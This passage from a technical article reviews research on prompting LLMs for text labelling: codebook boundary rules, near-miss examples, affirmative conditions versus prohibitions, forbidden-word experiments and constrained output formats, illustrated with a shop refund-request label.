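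*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a prompt on 1,033 examples, each with two marked actors and one correct label out of 15. The first version contained only the label names. The second added short definitions and grouped the labels into verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. The third added worked examples and rules for labels that are easy to confuse. One rule assigns peacekeepers sent to help to "aid" rather than "mobilize", the label for military and police moves that stop short of force. Another, meant to stop models from overusing "consult", allows that label only if a meeting is the main action and not a by-product of something else.

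The table gives the mean macro-F1 of four open models. The researchers also scored the same answers with the 15 labels merged into the four groups, and again with them merged into cooperation and conflict.

| Prompt | 2 classes | 4 groups | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.893 | 0.597 | 0.457 |
| With short definitions | 0.906 | 0.782 | 0.574 |
| With examples and boundary rules as well | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.633 |

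The final step added about 1 point with two classes, 3 points with four groups and 6 points with 15 labels. We would expect this pattern if boundary rules work by separating neighbouring labels, because they would help most where there are many close neighbours, although the two-class scores also had less room to rise. With 15 labels, all four models improved at this step, by 3.1 to 8.2 points, but the confidence interval for Qwen2.5 reached zero.

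The experiment tested the additions together, so it cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the examples. Another prompt, with one labelled example per class and a one-line reason but no full definitions, scored 0.490, only slightly better than the label names alone. Examples without definitions therefore did little for these models, although they may do more alongside definitions and rules.

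The choice of score also matters. On a subset of 312 examples, accuracy barely changed, from 61.2 percent with short definitions to 61.9 percent with the full set of rules. Unlike macro-F1, accuracy gives a rare label little weight, so the rules may have helped mainly with rare labels. If so, a shop would notice the benefit in its rare categories but might see little change in its total number of errors.

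With the full codebook, reversing the order of the entries without editing their content changed 21.2 percent of the predictions on the subset, although accuracy barely moved (61.9 percent before and 62.5 percent after). This is troubling because a model that applied each rule consistently would give the same answers in either order. The boundary rules did not cause the instability, since reversing the shorter codebook changed even more predictions (25.5 percent).

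The four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may follow a long codebook more reliably. An older system scored higher, at 0.824. It turned the codebook into hand-written statements, checked which of them the news report supported, and used a decision tree to choose the label. The distinctions in the codebook were therefore more useful when a program applied them in a fixed sequence.

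The task also differs from the parcel example because every text had exactly one correct label and "none of these applies" was not an option. The improvement therefore means that the models chose better between labels. It does not show that they would assign fewer labels to a message that should have none. A higher score also does not prove that a model is following the written rule, since it might have made the same choices without the rule. A later section describes tests that address this question with an artificial exclusion rule.

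### Boundaries drawn from experts' reasons

Deciding where the boundaries lie can take months. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a faster way, using transcripts of online mathematics lessons. Two experienced teachers had spent six months on a codebook for 29 things that tutors do, such as giving a hint or correcting their own mistake. Tutors' remarks that fit none of these went into a "None" class.

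Each codebook entry has an explanation, examples and three fields that clarify the category's boundary. "Near hits" are similar remarks that do not qualify, which most people would call near-misses. The field called "near misses" instead contains borderline remarks that do qualify. "Non-examples" are remarks clearly outside the category.

The researchers first had six models from different companies label 6,595 new remarks with an early version of the codebook. They then calculated how much the models disagreed about each remark:

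D = − Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

p_c is the share of the six models that chose label c. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. If three choose "giving hint" and the other three "giving answer", D is 1 / 2.58, or about 0.39. Strong disagreement suggests that the codebook does not make clear which label applies.

In the most successful method, the two experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and wrote a reason for each choice, without seeing the models' answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then revised the codebook entries. Under its instructions, it could add a criterion, boundary or exclusion only if it came from an expert's reason. It also had to fill empty boundary fields with disputed remarks, if the experts' reasons made clear which side of the boundary each remark fell on. The work took the experts an average of just under three hours each.

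The six original models then used each version of the codebook to label 4,032 other remarks. The table shows how often their combined answers matched the experts' labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without expert input | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, then checked and edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions | 55.2–60.5% |
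| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The gains were largest for the labels with the most disagreement. On the ten most disputed labels, weighted F1 (an average that counts common labels more heavily) rose from 0.295 with the early codebook to 0.568 with the one based on experts' reasons. On the ten least disputed labels, it rose from 0.660 to 0.727.

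The revision without expert input also filled in every boundary field, but accuracy did not improve. He, Zhou and colleagues suggest that in a borderline case a model can only guess which side the experts would choose. This seems right, because an exclusion is useful only if it puts the line where the user wants it. Another possible reason is that the prompt for this revision reversed the meanings of "near hits" and "near misses", so the revised codebook could have presented good examples as bad and bad examples as good.

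Experts answered six questions about each of 12 labels, including what resembles the category but should be left out, and why. When the model used these answers to revise only those 12 entries, accuracy reached 58.0 percent at best. It rose to 60.5 percent when the model could also revise the neighbouring labels the experts had mentioned. Neighbouring labels share a boundary, so a rule that excludes a text from one label may need a matching rule that assigns it to another.

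The revision from experts' reasons beat the experts' own codebook by 7 points, but it could change the explanation, the examples and all three boundary fields in 24 entries at once, so the study did not isolate the effect of exclusions, near-misses or any other single field. The experts also used this method last, after six months of work on the codebook and after trying the other two methods, so newcomers might need far more than three hours. The experts did not update their settled labels as their codebook changed, so its final version may have lost points for contradicting earlier decisions, but the test remarks had helped to shape that version, which should have given it an advantage.

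Like the event-coding scores, the accuracy figures do not measure over-labelling. Giving a label to a remark that should be "None" lowers accuracy as much as confusing one label with another.

### Varying the mix of examples

Experiments on computer code come closer to isolating the effect of negative examples. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a piece of Java code implements a particular algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. This is a good test of over-labelling because only about 1.4 percent of the 73,537 pieces of code in the test set did, so the right answer was nearly always no.

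In a preliminary test, the researchers compared random negative examples with near-misses. For bubble sort, a near-miss could be insertion sort or selection sort, which also sort a list but by a different procedure. The near-misses generally worked better, as Winston's argument predicts, and the researchers used them for the main experiment. The table shows precision followed by recall, averaged over seven algorithms.

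| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.90 |
| Two negative | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.86 |
| Two positive | 0.73 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Two positive and two negative | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
| Four positive and four negative | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.77 |

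Two near-miss examples alone raised precision by 7 or 8 points for every model, so they reduced false positives. Recall fell for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral but rose slightly for Llama. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from narrowing a fallback class.

However, two positive examples raised F1 more than two near-misses did for all three models, although the difference for Llama was only one point. Once a prompt had two positive examples, adding two near-misses changed F1 by no more than a point. Neumüller and colleagues conclude that two positive examples are the best compromise, because each additional example makes the model slower. Llama took three times as long for each piece of code with eight examples as with none.

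The models scored each piece of code from 0 to 4, and the researchers chose the cut-off that produced the best F1 for each model and prompt. A higher cut-off raises precision and lowers recall regardless of the examples. For GPT-4o mini, the cut-off was 3 without examples, 4 with two near-misses and 2 with two positive examples, so some of the differences in precision and recall in its column may come from the cut-off.

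A few comparisons avoid this problem because they kept the same cut-off. For Llama, adding two near-misses to a prompt without examples raised both precision and recall. Adding them to a prompt that already had two positive examples changed both by only one point. For Mixtral, adding near-misses to the positive examples lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.75 and raised recall from 0.73 to 0.81, which is the wrong trade-off for preventing over-labelling. In these experiments, near-misses helped most when the prompt had no other examples.

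These results may understate the examples' value for a shop. The models had very probably seen the textbook definition of bubble sort many times in training, so they had little to learn about the concept from the examples. What counts as a "refund request" depends on the shop's own policy, and a near-miss example about vouchers could give the model information it can't get any other way. None of these experiments tested a label of that kind.

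Models given the same balanced set of examples can also err in opposite directions. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) reports tests on light-verb constructions, phrases such as "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. Without examples, the main problem was under-labelling, as models answered "no" almost every time. Prompts with a positive and a negative example for each of several verbs largely fixed this. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 then reached an overall accuracy of about 84 to 86 percent, but Qwen 2.5 still missed many true cases, and Llama 3.1 8B produced many false positives.

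More examples are not always better. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) reports that scores for classifying software requirements rose with the first examples and fell when the prompt contained too many. Choosing examples worded like the text being classified gave better results with fewer examples. An exclusion list that grows by one entry after every mistake may have the same problem, although these experiments varied examples, not written rules.

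One response is to test each exclusion before keeping it. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, wrote several versions of the definition, the task description and the other parts of a codebook prompt for psychological concepts. A program then combined these versions at random, adding a different subset of the inclusion and exclusion criteria each time. The researchers scored each combination on texts that people had already labelled, and kept the best.

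The choice of prompt mattered most for concepts that require interpretation, such as whether a person has found something positive in a bad experience. The best prompt improved agreement with human labels on these concepts by up to 65 percent over an ineffective one, compared with 22 percent for the simpler task of recognising gratitude. These figures cover the whole prompt, not just the exclusions. A combination can do well by luck, so the final score has to come from texts that were not used to select it. The shop would therefore label a few hundred messages by hand, using some to choose the rules and the rest to check the result.

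### Wrong answers in prompts and in training

The negative examples described so far pair a text with a correct answer, such as a message labelled "not a refund request". People also use the term for a wrong answer that the prompt presents as a mistake to avoid, such as the late-parcel message labelled "refund request" with a note that the label is wrong. The evidence for using this second kind is weaker.

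In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared prompts for GPT-3.5 on seven sets of reasoning problems. One prompt showed a correct and an incorrect solution to similar problems, and told the model to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. Accuracy was lower than with no examples on six of the seven sets. Compared with a prompt that showed two correct solutions, it was lower on four sets and the same on three. The researchers got better results by using failures only to choose the examples. They found a problem the model had got wrong, then showed it the correct solution to a similar problem it had solved. These were arithmetic, common-sense and word-puzzle problems, so the result may not hold for labelling.

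Training can also include negative examples, which then change the model itself. To train SLIMER, Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues added one text without a name of the requested type for every text that contained one, so the correct answer was an empty list for half of the 3,910 texts. This gives the model practice in returning nothing, but the researchers did not report results without the negative examples.

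Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of wrong answers directly. They trained one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another on questions with incorrect ones. To choose between the options in a multiple-choice test, they gave each option the score

score = log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question)

where P₊ is the probability from the copy trained on correct answers and P₋ the probability from the copy trained on incorrect ones. An answer scores well if the first copy finds it likely and the second does not.

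On a test of school science, the original Mistral-7B model answered 60.0 percent of questions correctly. Training a copy on correct answers raised this to 66.3 percent, and combining that copy with one trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2 percent. Most of the improvement came suddenly, when increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Because so few wrong answers can't contain much new science, Hamdan and Yuret argue that the model already had the knowledge and learned to separate true answers from plausible false ones.

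They then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is "table salt". "Salt water" is a near-miss, "reduce the energy requirements" is a wrong answer to a different science question, and "is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test. The near-misses worked best, but even the unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70 percent.

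This is probably because training on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers learned to recognise them, and subtracting its score lowered their scores. The argument for exclusions in a prompt is similar, since positive examples alone do not make clear where the concept ends. But the two-copy method cannot easily generate text, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions. Adding a near-miss to a codebook also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a gain of the same size.

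## The case for saying what qualifies instead of what is forbidden

An exclusion list covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose the shop has excluded late parcels, damaged goods and vouchers from its refund request label, and a customer writes "I will ask my bank to reverse the payment." The list does not mention banks, so the model must rely on its own idea of a refund request. An affirmative condition states what a text must contain to get the label, such as "the customer asks the shop to pay money back". The bank message does not meet that condition, because the customer is not asking the shop for anything. There are far more ways for a message not to be a refund request than to be one, so an affirmative rule can be short and still settle cases that nobody foresaw.

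Supporters of affirmative rules also argue that models often disobey prohibitions, and that naming the unwanted content can make it more likely to appear.

### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic's guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, gives this advice on formatting: "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". For example, the user should ask for flowing paragraphs rather than forbid markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bullet points. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* applies the same idea to the length of answers, where positive examples tend to work better than negative examples or prohibitions.

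That guide also describes how a prohibition can fail even when the model obeys it. Opus 4.8 tends to design web pages with a cream background. The instruction "don't use cream" usually moves it to another fixed set of colours instead of producing variety, whereas listing the wanted colours works reliably. Similarly, a model told not to answer "refund request" could pick another wrong complaint label instead of "none of these applies".

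OpenAI gives similar advice in its help centre: "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". Its example of a weak prompt is a customer-service instruction, written in capitals, not to ask for a username or password. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, recommended prompts that "describe what good looks like". The current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no general rule about negative instructions.

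Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns about broad prohibitions. If a prompt asks for a company's profit and adds "Do not infer", the model may refuse to do simple arithmetic or to combine figures from different parts of a document. The guide recommends asking instead for calculations and deductions based strictly on the text, and adding a narrower prohibition, "Do not introduce external information." It also recommends placing negative constraints at the end of a complex prompt, because the model may ignore them if they come too early.

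The laboratories' sample prompts contain prohibitions too. Anthropic's sample for getting prose instead of lists includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and a sentence beginning with "NEVER". OpenAI's sample instructions for writing code tell GPT-6.2 not to use shorter variable names as a substitute for simplicity. Another Anthropic example keeps the prohibition in "NEVER use ellipses" and improves it by explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud. The companies therefore recommend stating the wanted behaviour, and often the reason, but they don't recommend dropping every "do not". None of these passages includes a measurement.

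Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80 percent of the standing instructions for Claude Code, its programming tool, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One of the deleted rules told the model to write no comments by default and never to write long ones. The replacement, which begins "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", is affirmative. However, Anthropic also removed examples and repeated instructions, so the result does not show how much the new wording contributed. Anthropic objected to the old rule because it was wrong for some requests, since complex code may need a long comment. That is a reason to avoid blanket prohibitions, but it has less force against an exclusion that applies to one label under a stated condition.

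### A forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often a model uses a word that the prompt forbids. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller version of the model that almost never answered "none" in the relation extraction tests. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". There were 500 each of idioms, facts, everyday knowledge, descriptions with an obvious last word, and surreal sentences. To check that the expected answers were the natural ones, Rana had a second model answer every prompt without seeing the expected answer, and kept only the prompts where the two answers matched.

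The next step was to measure how likely the model was to give the expected word when nothing forbade it. Rana calls this probability semantic pressure, or P₀:

P₀ = Σ_v P(v | prompt) × P(word ends | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, for example with and without a capital letter. The second factor ensures that "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. If P₀ is 0.9, the model would answer "Paris" nine times out of ten.

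Rana then added the instruction not to use the word anywhere in the answer, and drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all. An answer broke the rule if it contained the forbidden word. The curve that best fits the results is

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where p is the probability of a violation and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At P₀ = 0.1 the bracket is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which gives p ≈ 0.06. At P₀ = 0.9 it is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, which gives p ≈ 0.39. The table compares the curve at the middle of each range with the violations that Rana observed across the whole range.

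| P₀ | Prompts | Curve at the midpoint | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The instruction therefore fails most often where the user needs it most. In the top range, the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80 percent of the time without the instruction. The instruction helps there, but it still fails in 44 percent of cases, which is too often to depend on. The curve shows averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

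At the other end of the scale, where the model was already unlikely to use the word, forbidding it had almost no effect on average. Rana reports the change in the word's probability separately for failures, where the model's most probable answer contained the word, and successes, where it did not. Combining the two groups gives an average fall of about 0.56 in the top range. In the bottom range, the probability fell by 0.02 in the 942 successes but rose by 0.41 in the 62 failures, so the overall average hardly changed.

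This harmful effect is called priming, because mentioning the word makes it more likely. Across all ranges, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures (about 170) and 13 percent of successes (about 240), so the model still complied on most of the prompts where priming occurred. Most failures were cases of weak suppression. In 40 percent of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough, and in the remaining third it lowered the probability only slightly or not at all.

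Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" cannot explain why the model fails, although this is a popular explanation. Rana measured the model's attention and found this pattern in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. The first version of the paper left out the successes. For the corrected version, Rana added them, fixed errors in the measurement of P₀ and reran all the experiments.

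The difference between failures and successes appeared late in the computation. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each of which updates an internal vector, and a technique called the logit lens converts the vector after any layer into probabilities for the next token. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until the last six layers. For prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, it then reached 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures with the instruction, and 0.93 or 0.94 in both groups without it.

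Rana tested whether these layers cause the difference by copying the vector from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time. In runs where the model had avoided the forbidden word, copying the last layer's vector raised that word's probability by 0.38, because it undid the suppression. Copying into any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect. The instruction does affect the model, but in failures the late layers still make the expected word more likely.

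Rana suggests rules that avoid the forbidden word, such as "Use only general geographic terms", and expects them to help where priming is the problem. The experiment showed that a prohibition can be unreliable in one small model, but it did not test whether affirmative rules like this one work better.

### Forbidden words in a game

Prohibitions worked much better in a task that left the model other good answers. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player gets others to guess a target word by describing it without using forbidden words. They used 194 cards from the Italian edition and two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer.

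When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, only 34.0 percent of Gemma's descriptions and 24.7 percent of those from gpt-oss-20b without reasoning followed the rules. The researchers compared three ways of raising these figures. One was a plain prohibition in the prompt, which also ruled out words with the same root. Another was to block forbidden words while the model was writing, either by setting the probability of all matching tokens to zero in advance or by going back and choosing again whenever the model completed a forbidden word.

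| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Words blocked during writing | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The last method changed Gemma's internal representations instead of naming the forbidden words in the prompt. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature (a direction in the model's internal activity) that responded most strongly to it, and pushed the activity away from these features at every step. About 56 percent of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than with the plain prohibition.

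Naming the forbidden words therefore did much more good than harm here. Taboo allows many descriptions of the same word, whereas Rana's prompts had only one good answer and forbade it, which probably explains much of the difference. The same model followed the written prohibition on 97.4 percent of cards with reasoning and 72.2 percent without it, so a failure rate from a model that answers immediately may not hold for one that reasons first. People's written descriptions followed the rules 97.5 percent of the time, but their spontaneous spoken ones only 82.1 percent.

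Blocking words removed one kind of error but allowed another. The prompt never told the models to avoid the target word itself, and almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that revealed it. Similarly, telling a model "don't use cream" leads to a different fixed palette.

The prohibition in the prompt also seems to have made the descriptions less useful. People guessed the target word from 23.4 percent of the descriptions written under a prohibition, 38.1 percent of those written with words blocked, and 31.0 percent of those from the model with altered representations. These figures come from only about 160 guesses. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model too cautious, so it writes vague descriptions. They did not test an affirmative rule, so the study compares a prohibition only with technical controls.

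### From forbidden words to labels

*When F1 Is Not Enough* tests revised definitions on actual labels. The researchers start from the observation that a low score can have several causes. The model may misapply a clear rule, the codebook may be unclear or contradictory, or the reference labels may be wrong. Their audit has five steps:

1. Run the model on texts with known labels, and find the labels with an unusually low F1 or a large gap between precision and recall.
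2. Find out which other labels the model confuses them with.
3. Read five to ten of the affected texts for each pattern and decide what caused the errors.
4. Rewrite a codebook entry only if the same fault in its wording explains most of those errors.
5. Test the new wording on texts that played no part in the diagnosis.

The first codebook covers political violence in Pakistan and has 12 event types. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled 573 news reports for the diagnosis and another 1,045 for the final test. The model did worst on "Other". In the diagnostic sample, it correctly labelled only 42 percent of the reports that belonged in that category and labelled another 30 percent "Assassination".

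The original entry defined "Other" mainly by exclusion, as the label for an event that "does not fit into the other categories", and gave few conditions that a report could meet. The "Assassination" entry was too broad. Its definition required deliberate targeting, but a later sentence extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A report of an unexplained death could therefore count as an assassination.

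Under the revision, an event qualifies as "Other" if the report gives too little information about the perpetrator and the target to support a specific label, or if the event fits none of the specific categories, as when unexploded ammunition injures someone. The researchers then added a targeting condition to "Assassination", so a body with signs of violence now qualifies only if the report shows that someone singled out the victim, for example by attacking a named person at home. The table gives F1 on the final test.

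| Label | Original codebook | "Other" revised | Both entries revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Macro-F1, all 12 labels | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The two revisions together improved "Other" by 0.106, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.031 to 0.185. The affirmative conditions alone added 0.058, but the interval for that step included zero. "Riot" also improved, although its entry was unchanged, because fewer riots were mislabelled as "Other".

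The scores also imply less over-labelling. The test contained 100 true assassinations. Under the original codebook, the model used the label correctly about 75 times and wrongly about 26 times. After both revisions, it used the label correctly about 76 times and wrongly about 19 times, so the targeting condition removed false labels without losing true ones. Macro-F1 hardly moved because other labels got slightly worse. For example, recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

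That label had also scored badly in the diagnosis, but the researchers decided not to rewrite its entry. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses or hideouts had different reference labels, so no wording could have matched them all. A team that looked only at the score might have added an exclusion to fit inconsistent data.

To check that the model was using the definitions, the researchers replaced the label names with codes such as L001. F1 for "Other" still rose in the diagnostic sample, from 0.235 to 0.416. On the same reports, a Mistral model fine-tuned on the codebook's data scored only 0.232 on "Other", although its macro-F1 was higher than that of Llama with the revised text (0.787 against 0.753).

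The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Union summits into credit claiming, credit sharing, blame shifting and "Descriptive", the fallback for statements without credit or blame. Llama used the fallback too often because the codebook contradicted itself. One passage placed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something under "Descriptive", while another allowed statements about the future to count as credit claiming or credit sharing.

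In two added sentences, the researchers told the model to label a "must" or "should" statement "Descriptive" only when it credits no specific actor, credit claiming when it credits the speaker's own government, and credit sharing when it credits the EU or its partners. On 321 new statements, F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for credit sharing and from 0.709 to 0.748 for credit claiming. False "Descriptive" labels fell from about 48 to about 36, but correct ones also fell, from 67 to 59, and F1 for that label fell from 0.623 to 0.605.

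Not all of these improvements carried over when the researchers gave the same codebooks to another model, Gemma-4-31B. The revisions to the political violence codebook also raised Gemma's F1, by 0.052 for "Other" and 0.080 for "Riot". But the new "Descriptive" rule brought no gain on the new statements, where macro-F1 changed by −0.004.

Gemma made a different main error on the summit statements, often treating jointly earned credit as the speaker's own. The researchers wrote another rule that a statement crediting both the speaker's government and the EU with the same outcome counts as credit sharing. This raised Gemma's F1 for credit sharing by 0.044. Llama applied the new wording too broadly, so its F1 fell by 0.029 for credit sharing and 0.054 for credit claiming, and its macro-F1 fell by 0.035. An affirmative rule can itself cause over-labelling, so a team should test a revision on the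 model it plans to use.

### Why a forbidden label is different

Rana's instruction bans a word from the whole answer, whereas an exclusion criterion forbids a label only under one condition. The prompt has to name the label anyway, because the model needs the list of possible answers, so the advice to avoid naming the unwanted thing is hard to apply to labels. An affirmative definition of "refund request" names the label just as an exclusion does. If the name itself primes the model, both kinds of rule have this problem, although a long exclusion list may repeat the name more often.

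Rana's model also had no good alternative once the expected word was forbidden. A labelling prompt can offer one, either another label or "none of these applies". The 44 percent failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would break an exclusion in a codebook. The link between P₀ and violations may still hold in some form. If a model assigns "refund request" to nearly every angry message, it may break an exclusion more often than if it assigned that label only occasionally. A team can measure how often the model assigns the label by first running the prompt without the exclusion.

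The codebook audit combined affirmative conditions with exclusions. The new "Other" entry rules out using the label as a default "when a substantive class plausibly applies", and it excludes clashes between groups and the deliberate killing of a particular person. The new "Assassination" text includes a case that does not qualify and the label to use instead. The revised "Other" entry is also several times longer than the original and contains new examples, so the better scores could come from the affirmative wording, the exclusions, the examples or the extra information.

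The two kinds of rule can be logically equivalent. "Assign refund request only if the customer asks for money" and "Do not assign refund request unless the customer asks for money" permit exactly the same labels, so the wording matters only if a model responds to it differently. A list of specific exclusions is not equivalent, because it leaves every unlisted case open.

### The parcel rule in affirmative form

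The exclusion criterion for refund requests told the model not to assign the label just because a parcel was late, damaged or expensive, and not to count replacements or vouchers. An affirmative version could read:

"Assign refund request when the customer asks the shop to pay back some or all of the price in cash, to a card or by bank transfer."

The phrase about cash, cards and transfers serves the same purpose as the rule on vouchers. The table compares this wording with a list of exclusions that omits the sentence saying the customer must ask for money.

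| Message | List of exclusions | Affirmative condition |
|---|---|---|
| "The parcel came two days late. The driver apologised." | Excluded, because lateness is on the list | Does not qualify, because the customer asks for nothing |
| "A voucher would be fine." | Excluded, because vouchers are on the list | Does not qualify, because a voucher is not one of the listed payments |
| "I will ask my bank to reverse the payment." | Not covered | Does not qualify, because the request goes to the bank |
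| "I expect you to make this right." | Not covered | Does not qualify, because the customer does not ask for money |
| "Please put the 6 euros back on my card." | Allowed | Qualifies |

The same approach works for the other wrong label in the parcel example. "Assign rude staff when the customer describes disrespectful words or behaviour by an employee" gives the model a condition to check, and the apology does not meet it. The prompt should also include an instruction for messages that meet none of the conditions, such as "If no condition is met, answer none of these applies". This instruction prohibits nothing and, unlike a separate field for unwanted content, does not change the form of the output.

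The affirmative version also has a weakness, because it depends on how the model interprets "asks". A customer who writes "That was 20 euros wasted" has not asked for anything, but a model prone to over-inference could label it an indirect request. Over-generalisation and inferential overreach caused most of the true errors on the biology passages. An exclusion such as "a complaint about the price is not a request" explicitly rules out a particular inference, which an affirmative condition does not do. The sensible order is to write the affirmative condition first, run it on real messages, and add an exclusion for each recurring mistake.

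### What a fair comparison would need

Rana leaves the comparison of different phrasings to future work, the Taboo experiment had no affirmative condition, and the codebook audit changed several things at once. A fair test would need two prompts that draw exactly the same boundary, one with "only if" and the other with "do not, unless". Both should have the same length and examples, and put the rule in the same position. Otherwise one prompt could score better just because it contained more information, as may have happened with the longer "Other" entry.

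The labels should depend on decisions that a model cannot guess, such as whether vouchers count as refunds, because with a familiar concept the model might give the right answer without using either rule. The test messages should include clear cases, near-misses and messages that should get no label. The researchers should count false labels and missed labels separately, because F1 alone could hide the fact that a wording prevents false labels by suppressing correct ones too.

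A comparison between instructions that say what qualifies and instructions that say what is forbidden would need several versions of each, because small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In the event-coding experiment, reversing the order of the full codebook changed about a fifth of the labels. The comparison would also need several models, since the rule written for Gemma made Llama perform worse.

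The number of messages matters too. *When F1 Is Not Enough* includes a rule of thumb for planning such tests. Let d₊ be the number of texts that only the new wording gets right, and d₋ the number that only the old wording gets right. To have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs about

(d₊ − d₋) / √(d₊ + d₋) ≥ 2.8

If the new wording causes no new errors, d₋ is 0 and d₊ must be about 8. For an error that affects 4 percent of messages, the shop would then need at least 8 / 0.04 = 200 messages. Each wording will probably get some messages right that the other gets wrong. With 20 messages in favour of one and 5 in favour of the other, the result is 15 / 5 = 3, which is enough. With 20 and 10 it is only about 1.8, so the shop would need more messages to tell which wording was better.

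## The case for changing the output format and checking the answer

Exclusions and affirmative conditions both work only if the model applies them. The third approach is to change the output format so that the model always has a correct answer available, and then to check the answer it gives. For example, a program can delete every label that lacks a genuine quotation, whether or not the model followed the prompt.

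### Fields that must contain a value

Suppose the shop's form requires a main complaint, chosen from the four labels, and a customer writes "The parcel came on Tuesday, thanks." Every answer the form accepts is wrong, so even a perfect model would over-label.

Constrained decoding, which several companies offer as "structured output", enforces such a form while the model is writing. It sets the probability of every token that would break the form to zero and scales up the rest. If each answer is a single token, the new probability of an allowed answer a is

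P′(a) = P(a) / Σ_b P(b)

where the sum runs over the allowed answers b. Suppose the unconstrained model would give 90 percent to "none of these applies", 5 percent to late delivery, 3 percent to refund request and 1 percent to each of the other two labels. Without "none" on the list, late delivery rises to 5 / 10, or 50 percent, and refund request to 30 percent. A model that was right nine times in ten is now always wrong, and no reminder in the prompt can change that.

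Some prompts even specify what to invent. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells the model what to enter when it can't find the value for a required field. The model should use the form's default value or, if there is none, the first value on the list of permitted ones. A required text field gets a placeholder of hash characters, and null is acceptable only if the form explicitly allows it. Under these rules, the thank-you note would be labelled "late delivery" because that label comes first. Hash characters are easy to find later, but a false "late delivery" label looks the same as a correct one.

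*PhantomFill* (2026) isolates the effect of the form by presenting the same document and question in three ways. The model either answers in two to four sentences of prose, fills in a form with an escape value for every field, or fills in a form with required fields and no escape value. One test document is a support ticket whose body says only that the call audio was "not transcribed". The strictest form still requires the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. Anything the model enters there is invented, so the test doesn't need a judge to identify inventions. The test also includes documents for which a concrete answer is correct, to expose models that use the escape value too often. The paper concludes that models invent an answer when the form requires one.

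The shop could change its form in three ways:

- **Explicit null:** The refund amount can be a number or null, which gives the model a correct entry when the message names no amount.
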